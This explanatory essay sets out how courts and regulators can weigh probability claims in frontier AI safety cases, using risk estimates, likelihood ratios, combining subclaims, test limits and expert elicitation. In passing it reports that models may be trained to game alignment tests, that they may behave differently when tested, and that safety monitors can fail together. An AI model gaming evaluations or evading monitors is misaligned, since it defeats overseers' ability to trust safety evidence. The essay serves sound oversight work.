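# How courts and regulators should weigh probability claims in AI safety cases

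## What a probability claim in an AI safety case says, and who has to judge it

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method in its nuclear industry in 1965, and carmaking, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted it. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to adapt it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The developer (the company that builds the AI system) usually writes the case. An adjudicator (a judge, juror or regulator) may then have to decide whether to accept it.

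No developer can show that nothing will ever go wrong, so the main claim in a safety case is about probability. Under the definition in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), the estimated probability that the AI systems cause a catastrophe while in use must fall below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. Developers often express the probability in words, which makes the claim vaguer. For example, the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, a hidden tendency to act against human intentions) is "very unlikely".

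### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer who wants to release a model could argue that it gives attackers no dangerous help with breaking into computer systems.

The objective defines what "safe enough" means. It can include a number, as in the case Buhl and colleagues sketch, where a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. For their cyber case, Goemans and colleagues preferred the phrase "no unacceptable cyber risk". They hold that nobody can yet reliably evaluate numerical thresholds for frontier AI, and that tying test scores to such a threshold would suggest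 rigour the field lacks. Either way, somebody has to choose the acceptable level by weighing risks against benefits, because it cannot be determined from test results.

The argument works down from the objective to things people can check. Goemans and colleagues first split the claim into conventional attacks and novel ones. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an attacker, a route to harm and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer picks the easiest such scenarios, reasoning that a model unable to help with simple attacks is unlikely to help with hard ones. It then chooses proxy tasks, such as "capture the flag" exercises where the player must break into a practice system, and compares performance on them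 with the apprentice's.

The evidence consists of the scores and support for the steps around them, such as expert opinion that the exercises resemble real attacks and records showing that the testers followed good practice. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds. A case for a model that users reach through the developer's servers does not cover a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues also allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around the model, after which the developer must write a new case.

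A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or a step in the case. An obvious one here is that the exercises may not represent real attacks, in which case poor scores on them prove little. Novel attacks are a harder problem because nobody can list them in advance. For these, the template relies on monitoring after release and a commitment to revise the case. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches evidence directly to the claim about novel attacks without arguing why that evidence is enough. They also object more broadly that AI safety cases tend to treat a system as safe because its developer found nothing wrong at release. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and testing is only one step among many. This matters for any probability in such a case, because a figure based on late tests can be no more reliable than those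 tests.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases are effective, though most practitioners think they are.

### Three statements that sound alike

Suppose a developer makes three statements about one model that all sound reassuring: "the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000", "we are 95% sure that the risk is acceptable", and "this test result is 20 times more likely if the model is safe than if it is unsafe". Each is a different kind of claim, and none can substitute for another.

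A risk estimate is a stated probability that a given harm will happen in a given period, such as "the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000." It means little until the developer has defined the harm and the period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look safe or dangerous depending on whether the event is harm in a single interaction or harm in any interaction during a year. If the chance of harm is one in a million per conversation, a service that handles a million conversations a day will average about one harm a day.

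"We are 95% sure that the risk is acceptable" expresses confidence, the probability that a claim in the safety case is true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this confidence from the claim itself, using the example of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose record shows that such predictions fail one time in twenty. The 95% describes the forecaster's method and reasoning, and it is separate from the forecast even when the forecast is also a probability. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can trade the strength of a claim against confidence in it. The developer can claim that a model poses no cyber risk at all and accept lower confidence, or claim only that the chance of a given loss stays below some percentage and have higher confidence.

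An adjudicator who looks only at the risk estimate can miss most of the danger. Take a developer that is 95% sure its argument is right and the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and suppose that the risk would be 1 in 100 if the argument were wrong. The overall probability is then

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006,

or about 6 in 10,000. More than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is mistaken.

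Reviewers of real assessments have separated whether a risk is low from whether a report shows that it is. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

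Statisticians use the word "confidence" in another sense, which can cause confusion. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence for American judges, defines a 95% confidence interval as a range produced by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value about 95% of the time. A developer might report such an interval for the share of hacking exercises that its model can solve. The interval accounts for chance variation in the sample, but it does not show whether the exercises resemble real attacks.

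"This test result is 20 times likelier if the model is safe" describes the strength of a piece of evidence. Its technical name is a likelihood ratio: the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Kaye and Stern illustrate it with type A blood at a crime scene and a defendant who has type A blood. If the blood is the defendant's, a match is certain; if it came from somebody else, the chance of a match is 42%, the share of the population with that type. The ratio is 1/0.42, or about 2.4. How probable it is that the blood is the defendant's depends also on the other evidence, through Bayes' rule:

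posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

If the odds were even beforehand, the match raises the probability that the defendant left the blood from 50% to 70%. If the prior odds were 1 to 10, the probability rises to only about 19%, so the defendant probably did not leave the blood, even though the match is evidence against them.

The same arithmetic applies to the test that favours safety by 20 to 1. Somebody who began with even odds should now be about 95% sure that the model is safe, which may be why people so easily confuse the strength of the test result with the probability of safety. Somebody who began with odds of 1 to 10 that the model was safe should now be about 67% sure, and somebody who began at 1 to 100 only about 17%. The ratio of 20 can also be challenged. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether training has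 simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. If an unsafe model would pass nearly as often as a safe one, the ratio is close to 1 and a pass is almost no evidence of safety.

### Frequency and credence

All three statements reflect an older disagreement about what a probability is. Kaye and Stern describe frequentists as treating probabilities as facts about the world, such as a fair coin landing heads about half the time in a long run of tosses. Bayesians treat them as degrees of belief, which are called credences when expressed as probabilities. In the blood example, the 42% is a frequency, which anyone can check by testing enough people, and the even odds at the start are a credence. Kaye and Stern add that credences can be subjective without being arbitrary. They must obey the same mathematical rules as frequencies, and other people can hold them to shared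 standards.

A catastrophe that has never happened has an observed frequency of zero. A frequentist may then put its probability at zero, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes, while a Bayesian starts from a prior belief and arrives at something above zero. Zero is a poor guide because a clean record over a few years can hardly distinguish a very safe technology from a very dangerous one. A year without catastrophe has a probability of 0.9999 if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 and 0.9 if it is 1 in 10, so it favours the lower risk by a factor of only 1.1. Ten such years raise the factor to about 2.9.

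The remaining evidence is indirect: test scores, smaller incidents, the record of other technologies, and expert judgement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) notes that many new uses of AI have no accident record from which a regulator could derive even an acceptable failure rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models expected harm from measured capabilities and conditions of release, but finds the evidence on biological risks too thin to set a numerical limit. So people ask experts for estimates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% probability of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. These percentages are the experts' credences, not rates calculated by counting accidents.

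A developer may feel that it is more honest to describe a risk in words than in numbers. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A reader cannot tell from those words whether the risk had doubled or grown a hundredfold. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly criticizes phrases in companies' safety thresholds, such as "meaningful uplift", as too loose to enforce consistently. An adjudicator has to compare the risk with some limit, and a range of figures, however wide, makes that comparison possible, though Goemans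 and colleagues are probably right that a precise figure would often be false precision.

### What the law asks of evidence

Admissibility is whether a court may hear a piece of evidence at all, and weight is how much the evidence should count once the court has admitted it. According to Kaye and Stern, American federal courts will generally admit a statistical study that suits the issue, and the dispute is often over its weight or whether the evidence is sufficient. Admission does not show that a figure is well founded. They give the example of *State v. Garrison*, a 1978 Arizona murder case in which the court admitted a dentist's testimony that the chance of two sets of teeth being identical was about eight in one million, although the dentist did not know the formula behind the figure.

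The burden of proof determines which side loses if the matter is not proved, and the standard of proof is how sure the adjudicator must be before finding a claim proved. In an ordinary civil suit, the person who sues usually bears the burden, and the standard is "more likely than not". Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. In a safety case, the developer bears the burden. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is unsafe until convincing arguments show otherwise.

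If the evidence leaves an adjudicator exactly undecided on whether a model's yearly risk exceeds the legal limit, whoever bears the burden of proof loses. A developer who needs a licence would be refused one, but a citizen suing the same developer on the same evidence would also lose, and the model would stay in use. The standard of proof is also easy to misapply. It applies to the claim about risk, so a claimant who must prove it more likely than not that the yearly risk exceeds 1 in 10,000 does not have to prove that a catastrophe is more likely than not.

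### Courts and regulators

A court decides a dispute between parties. In the American and British systems, the parties choose the evidence and attack each other's, and the judge seldom looks for more, so the court must rule on what it has. Its judgment normally ends the matter unless there is an appeal. A regulator can act without a dispute, and it can demand further tests, permit a narrower use than the developer wanted, attach conditions and change its decision later. Buhl and colleagues report that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses a facility, and that nuclear regulators commonly comment on early drafts. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking AI systems after release and to revoke certificates as soon as new evidence undermines the safety case.

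This affects how each can treat an uncertain number. A regulator who doubts a risk estimate can allow a limited release and wait for better data, whereas a court will often have to find for one side. Access to information also differs. Parties to an American lawsuit can obtain documents from each other before trial, and Kaye and Stern urge them to use that stage to examine data and methods. Outside reviewers of AI developers have depended on the developers' consent. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had extensive non-public data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

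Some proposals would bring the two institutions closer together. Clymer and colleagues suggest that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", so that the regulator hears both sides and the AI system is in effect "on trial". Feakins and colleagues reply that safety authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases altogether. That history is a reason for caution, but a reviewer who reads only the developer's argument may still miss what it leaves out, which is the problem Clymer and colleagues want to solve. Both institutions can also use the same safety case. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could return to it after the event to assess whether the developer was negligent.

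A regulator could base its decisions mainly on estimates of the risk of catastrophe. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) discusses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In that scenario, this system cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The paper labels these figures as illustrative inputs, not estimates, but a lawyer or lobbyist could quote them without the label.

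An adjudicator given such a probability has to ask how the developer derived it from tests and assumptions. If experts supplied it, the adjudicator also has to ask who questioned them, by what method, and what the party that paid for the work stood to gain. A court has to decide whether to hear the number at all, an issue in the AI lawsuits of 2026, and then whether statistics alone can prove a case. Judges, jurors and officials also misread risk figures in ways that psychologists have studied, so adjudicators should check that they have understood the number before asking whether it meets the standard of proof. They also need to consider whether a forecast can justify a court order to stop AI development, what safety regulators did with estimates of other rare disasters, and what rules such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now require. Finally, they have to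 decide how much weight to give the probability.

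## How a safety case arrives at a probability

To calculate the probability in a safety case, a developer usually divides the main claim into subclaims, assigns each a probability and combines these probabilities. The method of combining them can affect the final figure as much as the evidence does.

Suppose that safety depends on ten subclaims all being true, and that the developer is 95% sure of each. If the subclaims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true reveals nothing about the others, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If nobody knows how they are related, the probability could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. The minimum is 100% minus the sum of the ten 5% chances of being false. The maximum applies if all ten would be false in exactly the same circumstances.

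Safeguards that back each other up need a different calculation. Suppose a filter on users' requests and a monitor on the model's answers each miss one attack in 100, and an attack succeeds only if both miss it. If the two fail independently, one attack in 10,000 succeeds. If every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, perhaps because both run on the same underlying model, one attack in 100 succeeds and the monitor adds no protection. Weaknesses often have common causes. A developer that ignores these causes will tend to understate the probability that all its subclaims are true. It will also understate the probability that all its safeguards fail, which is the more dangerous mistake.

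### Putting numbers on a cyber case

Bloomfield and Rushby set out the steps of Assurance 2.0, their method for building and checking safety cases, in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). Reviewers first check that the subclaims, if true, would establish the main claim. They then look for defeaters, and the developer must refute each one, change the system or the argument, or show that the remaining doubt is negligible. Only a case that survives these checks gets a numerical confidence.

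Barrett and colleagues tried an earlier version of the method on part of the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They used the claim that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. This claim rests on three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five more days, and the model goes offline within another day. There is also a side-claim, a condition for the step to work, that no time is lost between these stages.

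Each subclaim has its own evidence and its own side-claim about that evidence. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. That makes seven probabilities in all, for which Barrett and colleagues chose illustrative values between 60% and 90%. Detection, for example, gets 0.6 for the evidence and 0.8 for its side-claim, which multiply to 0.48. The other two subclaims come to 0.81 and 0.56, and the side-claim about delays has 0.8. Multiplying everything gives

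0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

If the developer adds up the doubts instead, they total 150%, so the guaranteed minimum is zero.

Seven fairly favourable judgements therefore give 17% confidence or no guaranteed confidence, depending on the calculation. To reach 95% for this fragment, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components under either calculation. Barrett and colleagues think that would be extremely difficult. One component requires forecasting whether executives would take a model offline when doing so cost the company money. The fragment is also only a small part of a full safety case, and 95% may be too low for the most serious harms.

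The calculation is more useful for comparing doubts. One doubt, or defeater, is that attackers often exploit weaknesses for a long time before anybody notices. If refuting it raised the strength of the detection evidence from 0.6 to 0.85, overall confidence would rise from 17% to 25%. Another is that staff might not follow the emergency protocol under pressure. If refuting it raised the strength of the evidence for a quick shutdown from 0.8 to 0.9, overall confidence would rise to only 20%. A developer with limited time should therefore work on detection first, even if nobody trusts the 17% figure.

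Multiplying the probabilities of subclaims means that each additional uncertain subclaim lowers the total, so a developer that replaces one vague claim with five careful ones may get a lower score for a better argument. Barrett and colleagues also cite interviews with 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one viewed them positively.

### Choosing how to combine the numbers

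Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying probabilities or adding doubts as a general method, because both give very low results and mostly ignore the structure of the argument. They now choose a formula for each step based on how the subclaims support the claim above them. Their example has three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence |
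|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 0.55 |
| Independent, and all must be true | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the ones before it | 0.90 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | average of the three | 0.85 |
| The separate shares are 50%, 30% and 20% | weighted average | 0.865 |
| One covers everything the others cover | the highest of the three | 0.90 |
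| Each independently addresses the same concerns | 1 − (0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20) | 0.997 |

In the third row, 0.89 is the probability of the second subclaim if the first is true, and 0.95 is the probability of the third if the first two are true. The seven-day claim has this form because nobody can respond to an attack that monitoring has missed. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that multiplication was the right method for that claim. They get about 22% because they leave out the side-claim about delays.

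The last row applies when different kinds of evidence support one claim. Suppose that testing makes a developer 95% sure that a program contains no unreachable code, and that an automated analysis makes it 90% sure of the same thing. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% of 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%. If the developer is only 90% sure that the methods are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by 0.9 and get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. This calculation assumes that the evidence gives no support for the claim if the methods are not independent, so the 89.5% is better read as a cautious minimum than as a best estimate.

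The same three judgements can produce 0.55 or 0.997 depending on the formula, and an adjudicator who received only the final number could not tell which formula was used. The formulas also measure different things. The probability that all three subclaims are true cannot exceed the probability of the least likely one, which is 0.80 here, so the last four rows cannot give that probability. They estimate how much of the doubt about the main claim the subclaims remove together. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this departs from the usual logic of probability. If a rule requires a developer to meet each of three conditions, only the first three rows are relevant.

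Averaging can also hide a weak point. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA found that earlier methods for calculating confidence could all give implausible results. In one of them, confidence that a system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4% when confidence that the list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 such a case would fail the logical check before anyone calculated confidence. That check deals with an obviously bad subclaim but helps less when reviewers accept a bad one by mistake. If 19 equally weighted subclaims stand at 95% and a twentieth at 50%, the average is still almost 93%.

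### Event trees and Bayesian networks

A safety case needs only enough evidence to support its claim, and it may leave out some of the ways harm could happen. Risk modelling begins with the harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define it as building scenarios that lead from a source of danger to actual harm, then estimating each scenario's likelihood and severity. They think developers should use the results as evidence in safety cases, but should not substitute a safety case for a risk model. They also point out that a test of what an AI model can do measures only a source of risk. The score contains no information about who will attack, which target they will choose or how well it is defended.

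An event tree starts with one event and branches at each later point where things could go well or badly. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a company releases a model that can design highly convincing phishing schemes. The tree then asks whether criminals adapt it for attacks, whether existing defences catch the new method, and whether an attack they miss compromises critical infrastructure. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities of the bad outcomes are 50%, 20% and 5%. The worst path then has a probability of

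0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.005,

or 1 in 200. Each figure has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The 20% must be the chance that defences miss an attack by criminals who have already adapted the model, which may be much higher than their failure rate against ordinary phishing. A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a harm back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Analysts often use fault trees to estimate how likely each safeguard in an event tree is to fail.

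Bayesian networks can represent common causes, which simple trees handle badly. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which nodes are uncertain facts and an arrow means that one fact affects the probability of another. A node for the attacker's skill, for example, could have arrows to both the filter and the monitor. Suppose that one attacker in 20 is an expert who beats each safeguard 20% of the time, and that other attackers never beat either. Each safeguard still misses one attack in 100 overall. Both miss the same attack with probability 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.002, or one in 500, which is 20 times the figure independence would give. The network also shows how to update the estimate during an attack. Once the filter has failed, the attacker must be an expert, so the chance that the monitor will fail too rises from 1% to 20%.

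Bloomfield and Rushby use a network to work out how much a successful test adds to confidence in a piece of software. The result depends on whether the specification and the testers' standard for judging the output are right, and a mistake in the specification can introduce errors into both the software and the standard. With their illustrative numbers, correct software passes 98.5% of the time and incorrect software 33% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the software is correct from about 98.5% to 99.5%, so most of the final confidence comes from the starting assumptions. They admit that their numbers were "plucked from the air" and value the exercise mainly for showing which relationships matter.

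Analysts who cannot settle on one value for a step can use a range. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer repeats the calculation thousands of times, drawing a value for each step from its range, and reports how the results are spread. This shows the uncertainty, but the spread is only as reliable as the ranges. Touzet and colleagues warn that the arrows in a Bayesian network are a strong assumption that is hard to fully validate. For new AI risks, experts have to supply many of the probabilities.

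### What testing can show

A developer can measure some failure rates directly. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 47,000. In statistics, 95% confidence here means that a system with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 or higher would have at most a 5% chance of passing.

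The required number of trials soon becomes impractical when each trial takes time. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the common requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The requirement is reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But engineers would need about three billion hours without failure, or more than 340,000 years on a single machine, to demonstrate it by testing alone. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody then had a way to show that complex software was this reliable, even by combining tests with other evidence.

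Finding and fixing faults does not remove the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini examined test data from a military-style command and control system in which engineers corrected faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to reveal the faults that cause frequent failures first, leaving the rare ones that take longest to find. A correction can also introduce a new fault, and engineers can become confident that it has not only by running the corrected system for a long time.

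Developers can run a language model through thousands of automated conversations cheaply, so they may find it easy to collect 30,000 trials, but it is much harder to make the trials represent real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a test predicts reliability in use only if its cases are statistically representative of what users will do, and that results from one environment do not carry over to another. A sample of ordinary conversations would contain few of the inputs that a determined attacker would try. Touzet and colleagues observe that an attacker who has failed 100 times will use those failures to design the next attempt. The attempts are therefore not independent, and a calculation that assumes they are will understate the risk. A model may also behave differently in testing than in use.

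Even if the trials were representative, 30,000 test conversations without a harmful answer would be consistent with up to 100 harmful answers a day in a service that handles a million conversations daily. The developer would need 30 million such test conversations to support a rate of one in ten million.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation gives the probability of harm only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks this assumption can matter more than the calculation. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

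P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "if", so P(X | A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. A report gives only this figure. The previous section used the same formula in its example of a developer who was 95% sure of its argument.

Suppose a report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues give the argument a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and catastrophe a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and catastrophe occurs is then one in a million, so the total is about 1,000 times the report's estimate. Making the report's figure smaller would hardly change the total. Lowering it substantially requires a more reliable argument, or evidence that the danger would be small even if the argument failed.

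A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low an estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Errors can be in the underlying theory, the model built on it or the calculations. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954, knew the relevant physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. The explosion yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

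Some people feared that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the risk from one type of dangerous matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far greater than the risk it was meant to measure. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap. The argument relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been here to observe it. Their corrected estimate was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original. The episode is good evidence that expert arguments contain unnoticed flaws, although correcting this one did not reveal a greater danger.

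Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could just as well lower a moderate risk estimate as raise it, but argue that an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. They also consider the objection that no activity could ever be safe enough because every argument might be flawed, and reply that independent arguments reduce the problem. A later analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that they would decay, and that any that did not would be unlikely to lose their electric charge. It also argued that if stable, neutral black holes could quickly consume the Earth, they would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for there to be a danger.

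Critics also worried that the reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so won't end the world. Ord and colleagues respond that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause disaster, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. Their own paper could also be wrong, but even someone who thought there was a 90% chance that reports should be taken at face value would have to raise the estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

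The weakest part of the calculation is the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. Ord and colleagues concede that this is the hardest figure to estimate, and their result depends heavily on it. If it were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total risk in their example would be two in a billion. When a proof of safety is flawed, we are left with whatever we had reason to believe without it, which may still be that the risk is low. The formula therefore sets no universal limit on how low an estimate can go. An adjudicator can still use it to identify two further numbers to ask for: the probability that the safety argument fails, and the probability of catastrophe if it does.

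Those questions apply even to estimates that sound beyond dispute. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should assess such experiments, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Any human argument for that figure is more likely than that to be wrong, so the figure is a sensible estimate of the overall risk only if a disaster would be almost as unlikely even if the argument failed. Engineers use the same reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby include an equivalent formula, citing a 2018 International Atomic Energy Agency publication on software in nuclear plants.

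Under the formula, strict AI risk thresholds require very high confidence in the safety case. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a yearly limit of one in ten million. If the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000 were the safety case wrong, the developer would need to be at least 99.99% sure that the case was right to meet that limit. With ten subclaims and no knowledge of how they depended on each other, it could guarantee this confidence only by being about 99.999% sure of each. Barrett and colleagues doubted that a developer could reach even 99.3%.

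### Expressing ignorance separately

Some researchers think a single probability is the wrong way to express so much uncertainty. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) asks readers to imagine a six-sided die with three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Based on the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides certainly has a star, and as many as four might. Lohn calls the 1/6 Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for a claim. The 4/6 is Plausibility, which is what remains after subtracting the evidence against the claim, and the gap between the two measures ignorance.

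These terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence. Lohn retells its best-known illustration, a courtroom, with characters from the game Cluedo. If Mrs Peacock is 80% reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard, the Belief that he is guilty is 80%. The other 20% is not evidence that he is innocent, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

Lohn proposes that experts assessing AI risk give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. An expert who states a 25% probability of catastrophe might mean (0.25, 0.75, 0), with no ignorance about the odds, or (0.001, 0.003, 0.996), with almost total ignorance. The Plausibility of catastrophe, which is the sum of the first and third numbers, is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Lohn uses this to reinterpret a study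 in which a sceptical group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1% and a concerned group put it at 25%. The two groups could in principle agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and differ only about the evidence against it and how much they did not know.

The extra numbers also create problems. Lohn converts the triplets to probabilities by dividing the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties. An expert with weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, such as (0.15, 0, 0.85), would then have to call catastrophe certain. Combining experts' opinions is even harder. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each opinion is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one standard rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of about 4% each,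 while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of about 32%.

Lohn acknowledges that these methods can give strange and varied results, and that experts may be worse at estimating Belief than probability because they have had less practice. The main aim is to communicate uncertainty better, not to measure it more accurately. Bloomfield and Rushby reject Dempster–Shafer methods for calculating confidence in safety cases. They object that users of the theory have never settled on one rule for combining evidence, and that it represents the logical steps of an argument poorly. A more familiar alternative is to assign a weight to each value in a range of probabilities, but Lohn argues that analysts can rarely justify the weights they choose.

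An adjudicator can use the idea without the mathematics. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers matter most when both are "very weak", as with the expert whose ignorance was 0.996. That expert's testimony would not be enough for a developer who had to prove that catastrophe was implausible, or for an opponent who had to prove that it was likely.

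## How experts' numbers are obtained, and how an interested party can distort them

Tests cannot supply every probability in a safety case. No developer can measure how often executives would take a profitable model offline, or what share of criminals would adapt a new model for attacks, so it has to ask experts. Expert elicitation is a procedure for obtaining probabilities this way when data are scarce. A careful procedure stops one loud or senior person from setting the figure, but it cannot supply knowledge that no expert has. Whoever selects the experts, words the questions and combines their answers can also change the result tenfold without lying.

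### From a question to a set of estimates

The organiser chooses the experts and defines the event precisely enough that two strangers could later agree whether it had happened. Each expert reads the evidence and writes down an estimate in private. The organiser then shows the group all the estimates, usually without names, and the experts discuss why the estimates differ. They revise their estimates, again in private, and the organiser pools them into one figure.

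The best-known way to collect experts' estimates is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a modified form called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate). Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, then a best guess, and then says how likely the true value is to lie within that range. Thinking about the extremes first should reduce overconfidence. The project's experts estimated how much language models of different abilities would help an attacker at each step of a scenario, so that analysts could later convert a new model's test scores into a risk estimate.

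Delphi and IDEA usually count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that weights experts by how they answer seed questions, whose answers the organiser knows but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside the expert's ranges. If eight do, the expert is badly overconfident and gets almost no weight. Among experts who pass this check, those with narrower ranges get more weight because their answers are more informative.

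Cooke's method assumes that skill on the seed questions carries over to the question of interest. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, cite growing evidence that accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate, but their own data come from a geopolitical tournament. Seed questions on AI could cover past incidents or test scores, but not a past AI catastrophe. A developer could favour its preferred experts by choosing seed questions on subjects they know well, so someone neutral should write the questions.

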